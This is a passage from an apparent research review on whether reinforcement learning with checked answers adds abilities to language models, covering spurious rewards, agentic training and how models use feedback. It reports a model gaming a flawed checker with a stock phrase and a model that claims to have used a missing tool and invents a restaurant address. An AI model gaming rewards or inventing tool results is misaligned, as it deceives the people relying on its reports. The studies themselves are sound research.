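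Wang and colleagues then changed the answer key. In this comparison, training with the original key gave 74.8%, and training with the correct value, 12.7, gave 73.4%. A key of 4, which the base model sometimes answered, gave 57.0%, and a key of 929,725, which it had practically no chance of matching, gave 64.4%. Removing the marks and keeping only a term that encourages varied output gave 63.4%, so about 27 points of the 39-point gain came without any marks. Part of the explanation is that training fixed problems such as the untrained model sometimes repeating a word until it ran out of space and never giving an answer.

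*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Grades for answers to one mathematics problem can't teach the model facts about chemistry, so any such facts that contributed to the improvement must already have been in the model.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, kept a large set of problems but corrupted the marks. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The gains were:

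| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Marks assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, and under Rad and colleagues' formula for unreliable checkers they produce no systematic change. In a later revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from training on such marks to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08 before it meets the limit. A token with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but it can't meet its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Random marks push tokens up and down equally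 often, so clipping could, on balance, favour whatever the model already tended to write.

This model tended to write Python code in its working, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With corrupted marks, the share of answers with code rose above 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is about half of the gain from random marks, so something else must account for the other half.

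### Contaminated tests and one family of models

Critics think memorization may explain the gains. The subtitle of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) names data contamination as the cause, meaning that test problems had leaked into the text the base model learned from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated set of problems, training gave stable gains only when the marks were correct.

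Shao and colleagues' results also support this. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models' training text, correct marks had a clear advantage, while the other kinds changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random and wrong marks did little for Llama models and for OLMo, a family with openly published training data, and sometimes made them worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly found that wrong marks improved a newer Qwen model but not Llama or OLMo, although there was weaker evidence that this Qwen model was recalling memorised answers.

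Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a simpler objection, that studies of this kind often underestimate the model they start from. A few worked examples in the prompt can raise a base model's score without any training, so the trained model should at least beat that score before a study claims that training improved its reasoning.

These objections seriously weaken the idea that marks needn't be correct. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* warns that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in capability. But the objections don't support the view that training adds abilities, because an answer the model had memorised, or a format it could have copied from an example, was also available before training. They also don't refute the pass@k results, which Yue and colleagues found with a Llama model and on programming problems too.

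### The case for new abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would beat the base model. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, ran more than 2,000 training steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference copy, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how often it tried. If that holds up, reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. However, the small starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model, not to a base model.

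A second criticism is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. It would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. A base model that guesses widely could therefore seem able to solve more problems than a trained model that commits to an answer. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and they find that by this measure training helps at large k as well as small. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and it can make mistakes.

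Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the model's reasoning by hand. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six of the hardest AIME problems, with a seventh too ambiguous to judge. Blind guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The samples are small, but guessing seems unlikely to account for most of the problems the base models solved.

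*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model more reliable at small steps it can already do, which lets it produce long chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. For example, suppose a problem takes twelve steps in a row and the base model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, and has only a 6% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training on short problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the twelve-step problem in 54% of its attempts, even though it never trained on problems of that length.

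Whether this is a new ability depends on whether one counts the individual steps or the whole solution. The model could already do each step, but in practice it could not produce the whole solution. The calculation also assumes that the model can already combine the steps. Controlled experiments try to test that assumption separately, using artificial tasks for which the researchers know which elementary skills the model has. In Countdown, for example, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* reports that such experiments find substantial improvements in pass@k, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found on ordinary tests.

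Composition also offers a way around the barrier in Rad and colleagues' formula. A model can't learn directly from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems may improve its chances enough that it occasionally succeeds, and training can then reinforce those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do in this way.

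### The same training at different stages of pretraining

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, which complicates comparisons between them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by applying the same reinforcement learning to snapshots of one model, OLMo-2 7B, from different points in its earlier training. They tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

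Early in pretraining, even correct marks hardly helped. Later, correct marks worked but random ones still had little effect. Once the model had entered mid-training, a stage that uses a narrower selection of high-quality and task-focused text, even random marks sometimes produced large gains. Two snapshots with the same initial accuracy of 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct marks. How much a model gains from the marks therefore depends heavily on the text it has already been trained on, in ways that its current score may not reflect.

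In the most tightly controlled comparison, Mao and colleagues gave two model snapshots the same attempts with the same random marks. One snapshot came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training.

| Who wrote the attempts | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Best of 16 runs | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier snapshot | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
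| Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later snapshot | Earlier snapshot | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later snapshot | Later snapshot | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The jump to 80% is remarkable, but the average gain in that row is only 4.5 points. Random marks usually had little effect and occasionally had a large one, and identifying the lucky run requires checking it against the correct answers. This variation may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random marks on an OLMo model. The difference between the snapshots is better evidence than the best runs, because the marks and attempts were the same and only the earlier training differed.

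In the middle stage, correct marks achieved what random marks could not, so information about which answers were right clearly mattered. The experiment doesn't show whether this information helped the model find a good way to use what it already knew or helped it assemble an ability it didn't have before.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging compromise. When the base model already succeeds at a task, training mostly makes it succeed more often, but near the edge of the model's competence, training may produce new behaviour. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though nearly all of it comes from small open models. Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the amounts of computation used in open research. A company that trains for far longer on harder problems may be working near the edge of its model's competence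 much more of the time.

### New skills and old premises

If the optimists are right, training teaches a model to build chains of reasoning that it could not have produced before. For example, a model that has read that loosening a certain valve releases water, and that water near a socket is dangerous, might combine the two facts and warn of a danger that no manual describes. That would be a real gain, including in reasoning about cause and effect, rather than just selection among existing abilities.

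But both facts came from text, and the marks tested neither. If one were wrong, better reasoning would only carry the mistake through more steps, whether the training had added a skill or brought out an existing one.

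## When does a checked answer bring news from the world?

Grading an answer could test a fact about valves if the answer key came from someone who had loosened a valve, or if the model could loosen one itself before answering. Single-answer training on mathematics allows neither, but some closely related kinds of training allow one or both.

The number of rewards is a poor guide to how much contact with the world an attempt involves. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained models to carry out tasks at a computer's command line. In each attempt, the model could issue commands for up to 16 turns and read what the computer printed after each one. Tests then checked whether it had completed the task, and the attempt earned a single reward of 1 or 0. An attempt at the divisor problem also earns one reward, but the model never sees what its actions have done. In Gernitis's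 experiment, every token earned a reward, but the model read none of those rewards. If the software showed a model its mark and let it try again, the model would see a result of its actions even on a mathematics problem.

### From a mathematics problem to a terminal

The model sets its own action in all of the following cases, so the table covers only the other three requirements for acting.

| Case | What the action falls on | What returns, and when | Could nobody compute the result from the problem? |
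|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | A comparison with the key | A mark, to the weights only | No, someone could |
| Puzzle solved in the head | A program that replays the moves | A mark, to the weights only | No, someone could |
| Puzzle played move by move | A board that changes | The new board, after each move | Only if part of the board is hidden |
| Program judged by hidden tests | A computer that runs it | A mark, to the weights only | Partly, since the tests are hidden |
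| Code interpreter | A computer that runs the code | The output, during the attempt | No, for a pure calculation |
| Search engine | An index that the query leaves unchanged | Pages, during the attempt | Yes |
| Proof assistant | A proof state that changes | The new state, after each step | No, someone could |
| Terminal | Files and programs that change | The output, after each command | Yes, if it depends on unseen files |

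Seeing the board after each move would help a real model solve the Tower of Hanoi, even though the rules determine every position in advance. The player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With six discs, the shortest solution takes 63 moves. A model can submit all 63 as a list, or the software can carry out each move and return the new position. If the model has to work out each new position itself and is right 99% of the time, it has only a 53% chance of getting through all 63 moves without losing track, whereas a returned board would correct each error before the next move.

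Minesweeper is different because part of the board is hidden. Opening a square reveals how many mines lie next to it, which nobody could have worked out from the starting position. The player finds this out by acting, although the action doesn't move any mines.

R1-Zero was also trained on code judged by hidden tests. Writing a program is a fuller action than giving a number, because the computer runs the program, which may crash or never finish. But the model doesn't see any of this, and anyone who knew the tests and the programming language could usually predict the mark. The exceptions depend on the machine itself. For example, if the checker imposes a time limit, the marks carry some information about how fast the computer is.

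A code interpreter returns its output while the model is still working. A model unsure how many divisors 360 has could run a short program that tries every number up to 360 and read the answer, 24. Like the screen in Tetris, the interpreter can correct a mistake that the model would otherwise repeat, but its result is still a calculation. A search engine or a database can return facts that the model could not get by reasoning about the question. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model that has to write a database query can first inspect the columns and run trial queries. It might find that a column stores "FR" where the question says "France". The query changes nothing in the database, but the model has acted on an outside system and read a result it could not have foreseen.

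AlphaProof, the theorem-proving system that Silver and Sutton gave as their first example of experience, interacts far more with its environment than R1-Zero did. It works in Lean, a proof assistant, by proposing tactics, which are small programs that each advance a proof by one logical step. If a tactic is valid, Lean executes it and returns a new list of what is known and what remains to be proved. AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. These rewards are frequent but always the same, so the new information comes from the returned state.

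Unlike most of the world, Lean can save any state and return to it, so AlphaProof never has to commit to a step. It keeps a tree of possible proofs and extends whichever branch looks promising. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* compares this to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. Training teaches the network to predict useful tactics and to estimate how many more steps a proof needs, but not to predict the next state, because Lean supplies it. Failed attempts are thrown away. In Sutton's terms, AlphaProof learns its policy and value function, but its transition model is Lean, a separate piece of software.

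Given two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, AlphaProof solved 33% of a large set of past Olympiad problems. It solved 58% with far more computing and further training on variants of each problem.

A terminal's output, unlike Lean's, depends on more than logic. One command can create a file that changes what a later command does, and the output often depends on files that the task description doesn't mention. A model can therefore find out how an unfamiliar system responds by acting on it, and can do so many times before the attempt receives its one reward.

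### Where the answer key comes from

Where the answer key comes from also matters, apart from what happens during the attempt. Someone can compute the key (as with the divisors of 360), record it from events, or measure it in an experiment.

Forecasting uses recorded keys. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and gave a 14-billion-weight model each question with news headlines from before a chosen date. The model reasoned and gave a probability p that the event would happen. With y as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward was

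−(p − y)²

The Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast, rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 loses 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 1 loses 0.30.

Ordinary GRPO made the model overconfident. About 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when the researchers stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation. The division had shrunk the rare large penalties for confident mistakes. Their best version used a different method and 100,000 additional generated questions, and averaged seven forecasts for each question. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the betting market.

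Nothing came back during these attempts, but the marks contained real news from the world because, unlike in mathematics, nobody could have computed the outcomes from the questions. This is still observation, because the forecast had no effect on the event, and anyone who read the outcome in a newspaper could work out the reward for every possible forecast. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, since on a second pass it would simply have learned what happened.

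In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) kept the same kind of key but let the model gather its own evidence. The model had up to ten turns to search the web, read pages and look up economic data before it submitted one probability and earned one reward. Filters removed anything published after the forecast date. Training cut the average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25. It also cut the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and how often events happened, from 0.185 to 0.128.

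Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their small model beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. The two scores are practically tied, and both are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market price still scored 0.189. The experiment is better evidence that training changes how a model searches than that it makes the model a good forecaster.

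In both studies, the outcomes were already known when the model answered. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which the model searches and makes a forecast before the event, and the forecast is checked against what happens. Waiting for the outcome makes leaks much easier to prevent, but the forecast is still not an intervention on the event.

An answer key can also come from someone else's intervention. Suppose a question asks whether switching off gene A lowers the activity of gene B, and the key comes from a laboratory that switched gene A off in a random half of its cells. The mark then carries information about P(B | do(A = off)), even though the model didn't run the experiment. Researchers have already applied training with checked answers to chemistry and biomedicine, as Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*.

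It may not matter much that the laboratory acted instead of the model. To learn an action's effect, a learner needs to know that nothing else determined the choice of action, and somebody else's experiment can guarantee that. In the game with the prize and the frog, the expert always found the prize, so people watching the recordings couldn't rule out a stagehand. They could rule one out by watching a recording of an ignorant player who opened a box at random and found a frog. Answer keys based on experiments could therefore correct some of the mistakes that a base model picks up from text. However, they can't show the model how things respond to its own outputs, and the model doesn't choose the next experiment.

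In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) use a simulator in place of a laboratory. Their software applies a randomly chosen intervention to a simulated system and generates the resulting data. The model has to identify the intervention from noisy and confounded evidence, and its answer is checked against the one the software applied. Supervised fine-tuning raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.159 to 0.637, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.757, higher than any model they tested without this training, including leading commercial ones. The model gets better at diagnosing interventions it did not make itself. Whether that carries over to real systems depends on how closely the simulator resembles them.

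### Answering questions about interventions

A model can also train on questions about interventions whose keys need no experiment at all. Suppose the water is on in 90% of kitchens, a loosened valve floods the floor whenever the water is on, and 95% of the people who loosen a valve have turned the water off first. The floor stays dry in 95% of the recorded cases. If someone loosened the valve in a kitchen chosen at random, without touching the water supply, the chance of a dry floor would be

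P(dry | do(loosen)) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10

A problem that states all these figures is a mathematics problem about causes. A model that answers it correctly has applied the do-operator properly but learned nothing about how often the water is on in real kitchens.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen models on questions of this type. Each prompt described ten two-valued variables, the arrows between them and all the probabilities, and asked for a distribution under an observation, an intervention or a counterfactual. The model earned most of the reward if its answer was within 0.01 of the computed one. For observation and intervention questions, reinforcement learning beat supervised training on the answers alone in models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. It did not with 3 billion weights, or for counterfactual questions at any size. Where it worked, the models made fewer errors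 such as treating an intervention as an observation.

Intervention questions normally require knowledge that observations can't provide. Lu, Zhao and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when the prompt contains the whole causal model. Intervention questions then even become easier than observation questions, because fixing a variable takes less arithmetic than reasoning backwards from its observed value. The training therefore teaches how to calculate a causal conclusion from a model that someone else has supplied, but gives no practice in finding out by experiment which variables affect which.

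Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) report the most striking scores in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* They generated random causal models and trained a 14-billion-weight language model on 3,500 questions about them, again with the necessary probabilities in the prompt. On CaLM, an existing test of causal calculation, the language model's accuracy rose from 27% to 51% after a short supervised stage and to 93.5% after GRPO, compared with 55.4% for OpenAI's o3.

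Part of that gap may come from the answer key. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, a variable called "appearance" is high in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and in 5.11% of cases with high congestion. The question is whether high congestion would have made high appearance more likely in the low-congestion cases. It would have made it less likely, so the answer should be no, but the key lists yes because it subtracts the probabilities in the opposite order. Chen and colleagues copied CaLM's method to build their questions. On this type of question, o3 scored 30%, compared with 84% on simpler questions about average effects. If CaLM also subtracts in the opposite order, training on such questions would teach a model to match the key, while an untrained model that answered the question as written would be marked wrong.

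### What agentic training leaves out

One might expect agentic reinforcement learning to train the model to predict the results of its actions, but the usual method deliberately avoids this.

The record of an agentic attempt contains both tokens the model wrote and tokens a tool returned. If GRPO's update also applied to a page from a search engine, a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write that page itself, and an unsuccessful one less likely. The update therefore skips the returned text, a practice called loss masking. *What Broke & Why* warns that engineers can easily break this rule by accident, and advises them to write code that stops with an error if the mask is missing or empty. *ReToolSQL* adds that a model trained on returned rows could memorise the contents of the database. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on a 7-billion-weight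 Qwen model, and the mask led to larger gains and steadier training.

The returned text stays in the context, so the model can use it to choose its next action. Training can therefore teach the model that reading the error log tends to help, without teaching it what the log will contain.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO made a model much better at terminal tasks without making it noticeably better at predicting what commands do. Training raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate on held-out tasks from 34% to 55%. But when they gave the model records of another model's work, the probability it assigned to what the terminal had actually printed had barely changed.

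Their own method keeps GRPO for the model's commands and adds a separate term for the terminal's output:

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × prediction loss

The prediction loss is the same one used in ordinary text prediction, so it teaches the model to expect what happened whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Adding it made the models much better at predicting terminal output, including output from commands they hadn't chosen. They also completed more tasks. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 harder tasks with five attempts at each, the 8-billion-weight model succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts (5.2%), compared with 12 (2.7%) for GRPO alone. A 14-billion-weight model had 48 successes instead of 23. For a model that had first imitated about 15,000 expert transcripts, the added loss brought only one more success.

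The weight on the extra term has to be small. When the researchers raised it from 0.05 to 0.2, some models started issuing useless commands whose output was easy to predict. Some output is also unpredictable, and the ordinary loss emphasizes it heavily because the loss on a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p, which has no upper limit. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces this with 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1, and ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently.

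A model can also learn consequences from actions that another model chose. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 terminal transcripts generated by a DeepSeek model, with terminal output making up about 45% of the tokens. Training a model to imitate only the commands made it worse at predicting the output. Training it on both commands and output avoided this loss. The two versions performed about equally well at first, but their results differed after the same reinforcement learning. With 4 billion weights, the version trained on both succeeded in 7.2% of attempts at TerminalBench-2.0, compared with 5.6% for the version trained only on commands. With 8 billion, the version trained on both did slightly worse on single attempts but solved 24 tasks instead of 21 within 16 attempts.

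These success rates are low, and the differences between them amount to a few tasks. The measurements of prediction are more informative. They suggest that a model learns little about what its actions will do from acting and reading the results, unless the training objective also includes those results.

### When the checker is wrong

Even in single-answer training, the checker is the one real system whose behaviour the model can learn by acting on it. There is nothing to learn if the checker does exactly what the problem implies, but many checkers do not.

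Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, collect evidence that checkers both reject right answers and accept wrong ones. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. Such a program may reject 12/36 because its answer key lists 1/3. Language models used as checkers tend to accept too many answers. Some accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a certain stock phrase.

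Rad and colleagues analysed what happens when such mistakes are random. Their theory depends on one number:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6, and the model still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. If J is zero, training on the marks doesn't consistently favor right or wrong answers, and if J is negative, it favors wrong ones. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the marks on Python problems for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicted.

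A checker's mistakes are worse when they follow a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of answers that begin with a certain phrase, whether they are right or wrong. Attempts that happen to use the phrase then score above their group's average, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every attempt uses it, J is zero and solving the problem no longer gives any advantage.

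A model trained in this way has learned a fact about a real system. The model varied its output, the program responded in a way that nobody could have deduced from the problem, and training adjusted the weights based on that response. This meets all four requirements for acting, even though the model received no feedback during any single attempt. It is also the kind of learning that developers try hardest to prevent. For example, Lean has a placeholder that lets a user leave a gap in a proof. AlphaProof's environment therefore rejects any step that uses it, and a separate final check confirms that the finished proof relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

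The model learns something narrow from a flawed checker, and it may not stay true. An engineer can fix the checker overnight, and a phrase that exploited the flaw then earns no reward.

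## Do models trained this way cope when they must act?

If single-answer training mainly teaches a model to search through its own reasoning, it should help little on tasks where the model has to use the results of its actions. It might even do harm, since a model that never sees such results during training could come to rely on its reasoning alone. The best test would be to give a model only single-answer training and compare how it handles feedback before and after. A few experiments come close to this, but most released reasoning models have also had other kinds of training, so comparing two of them reveals less about the effect of single-answer training.

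### Five tries at the same problem

The simplest feedback is to tell a model that its answer was wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, gave models up to five turns at each mathematics problem. After a wrong answer, the model saw its earlier attempts and a bare request to try again. They tested a 3-billion-weight Qwen model after single-turn reinforcement learning (their term for single-answer training). The model gave the same answer every time on about 70% of the problems it failed in all five turns.

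They also compared released models with the versions those models started from, and measured the share of answers that the model had not already given to the same problem.

| Training method | Weights | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO, an older method with a critic | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
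| Dr. GRPO, another variant | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |

The share fell in every pair. Method and size vary together here, so the table can't show which method reduces variety the most.

Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the repetition by the shape of the trained model's answer distribution. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent draws match with probability

Σ q(y)² ≥ e^(−H)

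where H is the entropy of the distribution, measured with natural logarithms. Training lowers the entropy by concentrating probability on a few answers, so matches become more common. The argument assumes that the model draws from the same distribution in every turn, whatever the feedback.

Suppose a trained model answers the divisor problem with 22 in 88% of attempts, with the correct 24 in 5%, and with other wrong numbers in the remaining 7%. If it ignores the feedback and draws again each time, it fails all five attempts with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. Every answer is 22 in 68% of those failures ((0.88 ÷ 0.95)⁵), which is close to the 70% in the experiment. So the repetition doesn't show that training made the model worse at using feedback. The model may have ignored feedback before training too, and training may only have made its most common answer more likely.

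A firmer model does lose more by ignoring feedback, though. If the model ruled out 22 after the first failure and kept the relative probabilities of its other answers the same, the chance of 24 on the next try would rise from 5% to 5/12, or 42%. It would then solve the problem within two tries about 42% of the time, compared with 10% if it drew again without ruling out 22.

The transcript may add to the problem because it contains the model's earlier answer. A model that treats its own words as evidence, like the fast-food assistant Ortega and colleagues imagined, would take its earlier answer of 22 as a sign that 22 is correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

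Their results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, make the failure easier to judge. A model that never repeated a rejected option would always succeed within four tries. A model that picked an option at random on each try would succeed within five tries with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 75.2% before training and 66.8% after single-turn training on mathematics, worse than random guessing. Answers in the wrong format may explain some of this. But the score rose after single-turn training for three of the five models they tested, and none reached 76% before or after it. These models were already poor at ruling out options, so the training can't be the only cause.

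Practice at retrying helped. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the models with up to five turns per problem, gave smaller rewards for right answers that came later, and penalized repeated answers. The 3-billion-parameter model then reached 85.2% on MMLU, although it had trained only on mathematics. The share of its answers that were new rose from 80% to more than 90% during training. Their main result was a success rate up to 14% higher than that of single-turn training.

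### A conflicting result

A second group, Liu, Song and colleagues at Tencent (2025), repeated the comparison and came to the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. One version got a single turn per problem. The other got several, and after each wrong answer they told it that the answer was incorrect and that it should reflect and try again. They then tested each version with eight turns of feedback and, separately, with eight independent tries.

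The two versions did about equally well with eight turns, but the version trained over several turns did worse with independent tries. It did worse whether the researchers rewarded every response in a successful attempt or only the last one. The gap shrank when they reduced the reward for later successes to 1 ÷ log₂(t + 1), where t is the number of turns used. The reward for a right answer is then 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third, so training favours getting the first answer right.

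Part of the conflict comes from measurement. The first study got its 14% gain by comparing a model that had five turns of feedback with a single-turn model that had five independent tries. Liu, Song and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair, because knowing which answers are wrong is an advantage in itself. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave both models five turns, the relative gain at the peak was a little over 6%.

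The choice of test problems matters too. In the first study, the 3-billion-weight model scored 93.0% on GSM8K within five tries after single-turn training on other mathematics problems, and 95.3% after multi-turn training. On the harder problems used for training, the scores were 79.7% and 88.5%. GSM8K therefore leaves little room to show a benefit from multi-turn training, and the Tencent group tested only on GSM8K.

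Oddly, the Tencent researchers set the sampling temperature to 0 for testing, which normally makes a model choose its most likely token every time. Eight "independent" tries should then be nearly identical, so success in any of them would mean little more than success on the first. The researchers report that the single-turn model scored about the same with eight of these tries as with eight turns of feedback. If the tries were nearly identical, the seven extra turns with feedback hardly helped this model, as we would expect from the repetition in the first study. The other version gave weaker first answers and caught up over the later turns. On this reading, the second study partly confirms the first, and also shows that learning to retry can make the first answer worse.

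Liu, Song and colleagues also give a reason why feedback should matter little here. They distinguish tasks with complete information, where the problem contains everything needed to solve it, from tasks where each turn uncovers something the next one needs. Mathematics is the first kind, and a failed calculation adds almost nothing to what the model could work out by starting again. The eight buttons and the lamp would be the second kind. Neither study tested that kind of task, so both examine only how models use feedback that adds very little information.

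Neither study is evidence that single-answer training is harmful overall. A model that usually gets the answer right the first time has less need to revise. In the first study, single-answer training raised the 3-billion-weight model's success within five tries from 52.3% to 79.7% on the training problems.

### Tools that do not exist

To use tools, a model has to recognize which ones it has. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test of this from 296 tools in *The Reasoning Trap*. In half of the test, the user asks for a named tool, but the model has no tools at all. In the other half, the request requires a particular tool, but the model has only an irrelevant one. The right response is to say that the tool is missing. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, asked to use a tool to look up the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious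 St, Foodville, USA".

That model had not yet had any single-answer reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on GSM8K alone, a pure form of such training. As its accuracy on the word problems rose, so did its rate of invented or misused tools, in both halves of the test. This is the most direct evidence that practice on mathematics can harm behaviour when a model must act. The result is a published curve from one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

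Agentic training produced a much larger increase in the same study. Yin, Sha and colleagues trained copies of the model on artificial tasks that involved calling tools and reading the results. Only some copies had to write out their reasoning first.

| Training on tool tasks | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Average reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
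| Tool calls without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning, then tool calls | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

So reading real results during training did not protect the model from inventing tools. The model in the bottom row had not become worse at using the tools it did have, since its score on the multi-turn part of a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6% before training to 23.5% after. Every training task came with tools that could solve it, so the model could earn rewards by calling tools and had no chance to learn when to decline. The model had contact with an environment, so a lack of contact can't explain this failure. The range of situations in training seems to matter more.

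Written reasoning contributes to the problem even without further training. Some Qwen models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off. With an irrelevant tool available, switching it on raised the failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8% in an 8-billion-weight model, but only from 46.6% to 50.7% in a 32-billion-weight one. DeepSeek-R1 also failed more often than DeepSeek-V3, the related model without the reasoning training. Its failure rate was 17.6% against V3's 10.8% with no tool, and 42.6% against 33.8% with an irrelevant one. But R1 went through several stages of training, so the difference can't be attributed to single-answer training alone.

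The test is also strict, because the language model that judged the responses was told to count any direct answer to the request as an invention, even if the tested model never mentioned a tool. Further training on examples of honest refusals cut the worst model's failure rate with no tool from 90.2% to 55.8%, but also lowered its reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Questions with something missing

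An agent has to notice that it lacks a fact before it can look for it. Single-answer training gives a model no practice at this, because every problem has an answer. The reward also discourages admitting ignorance, since a guess sometimes earns it and an admission never does. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard problem end with an admission that the model can't find the answer, while the eighth guesses and happens to be right. GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 and each admission −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight attempts get 0 and nothing changes.

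*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models hold back when they should. It combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight being stated. For mathematics, the researchers took ordinary word problems and removed everything before the final question. A response counted as holding back if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out what was missing or asked for it.

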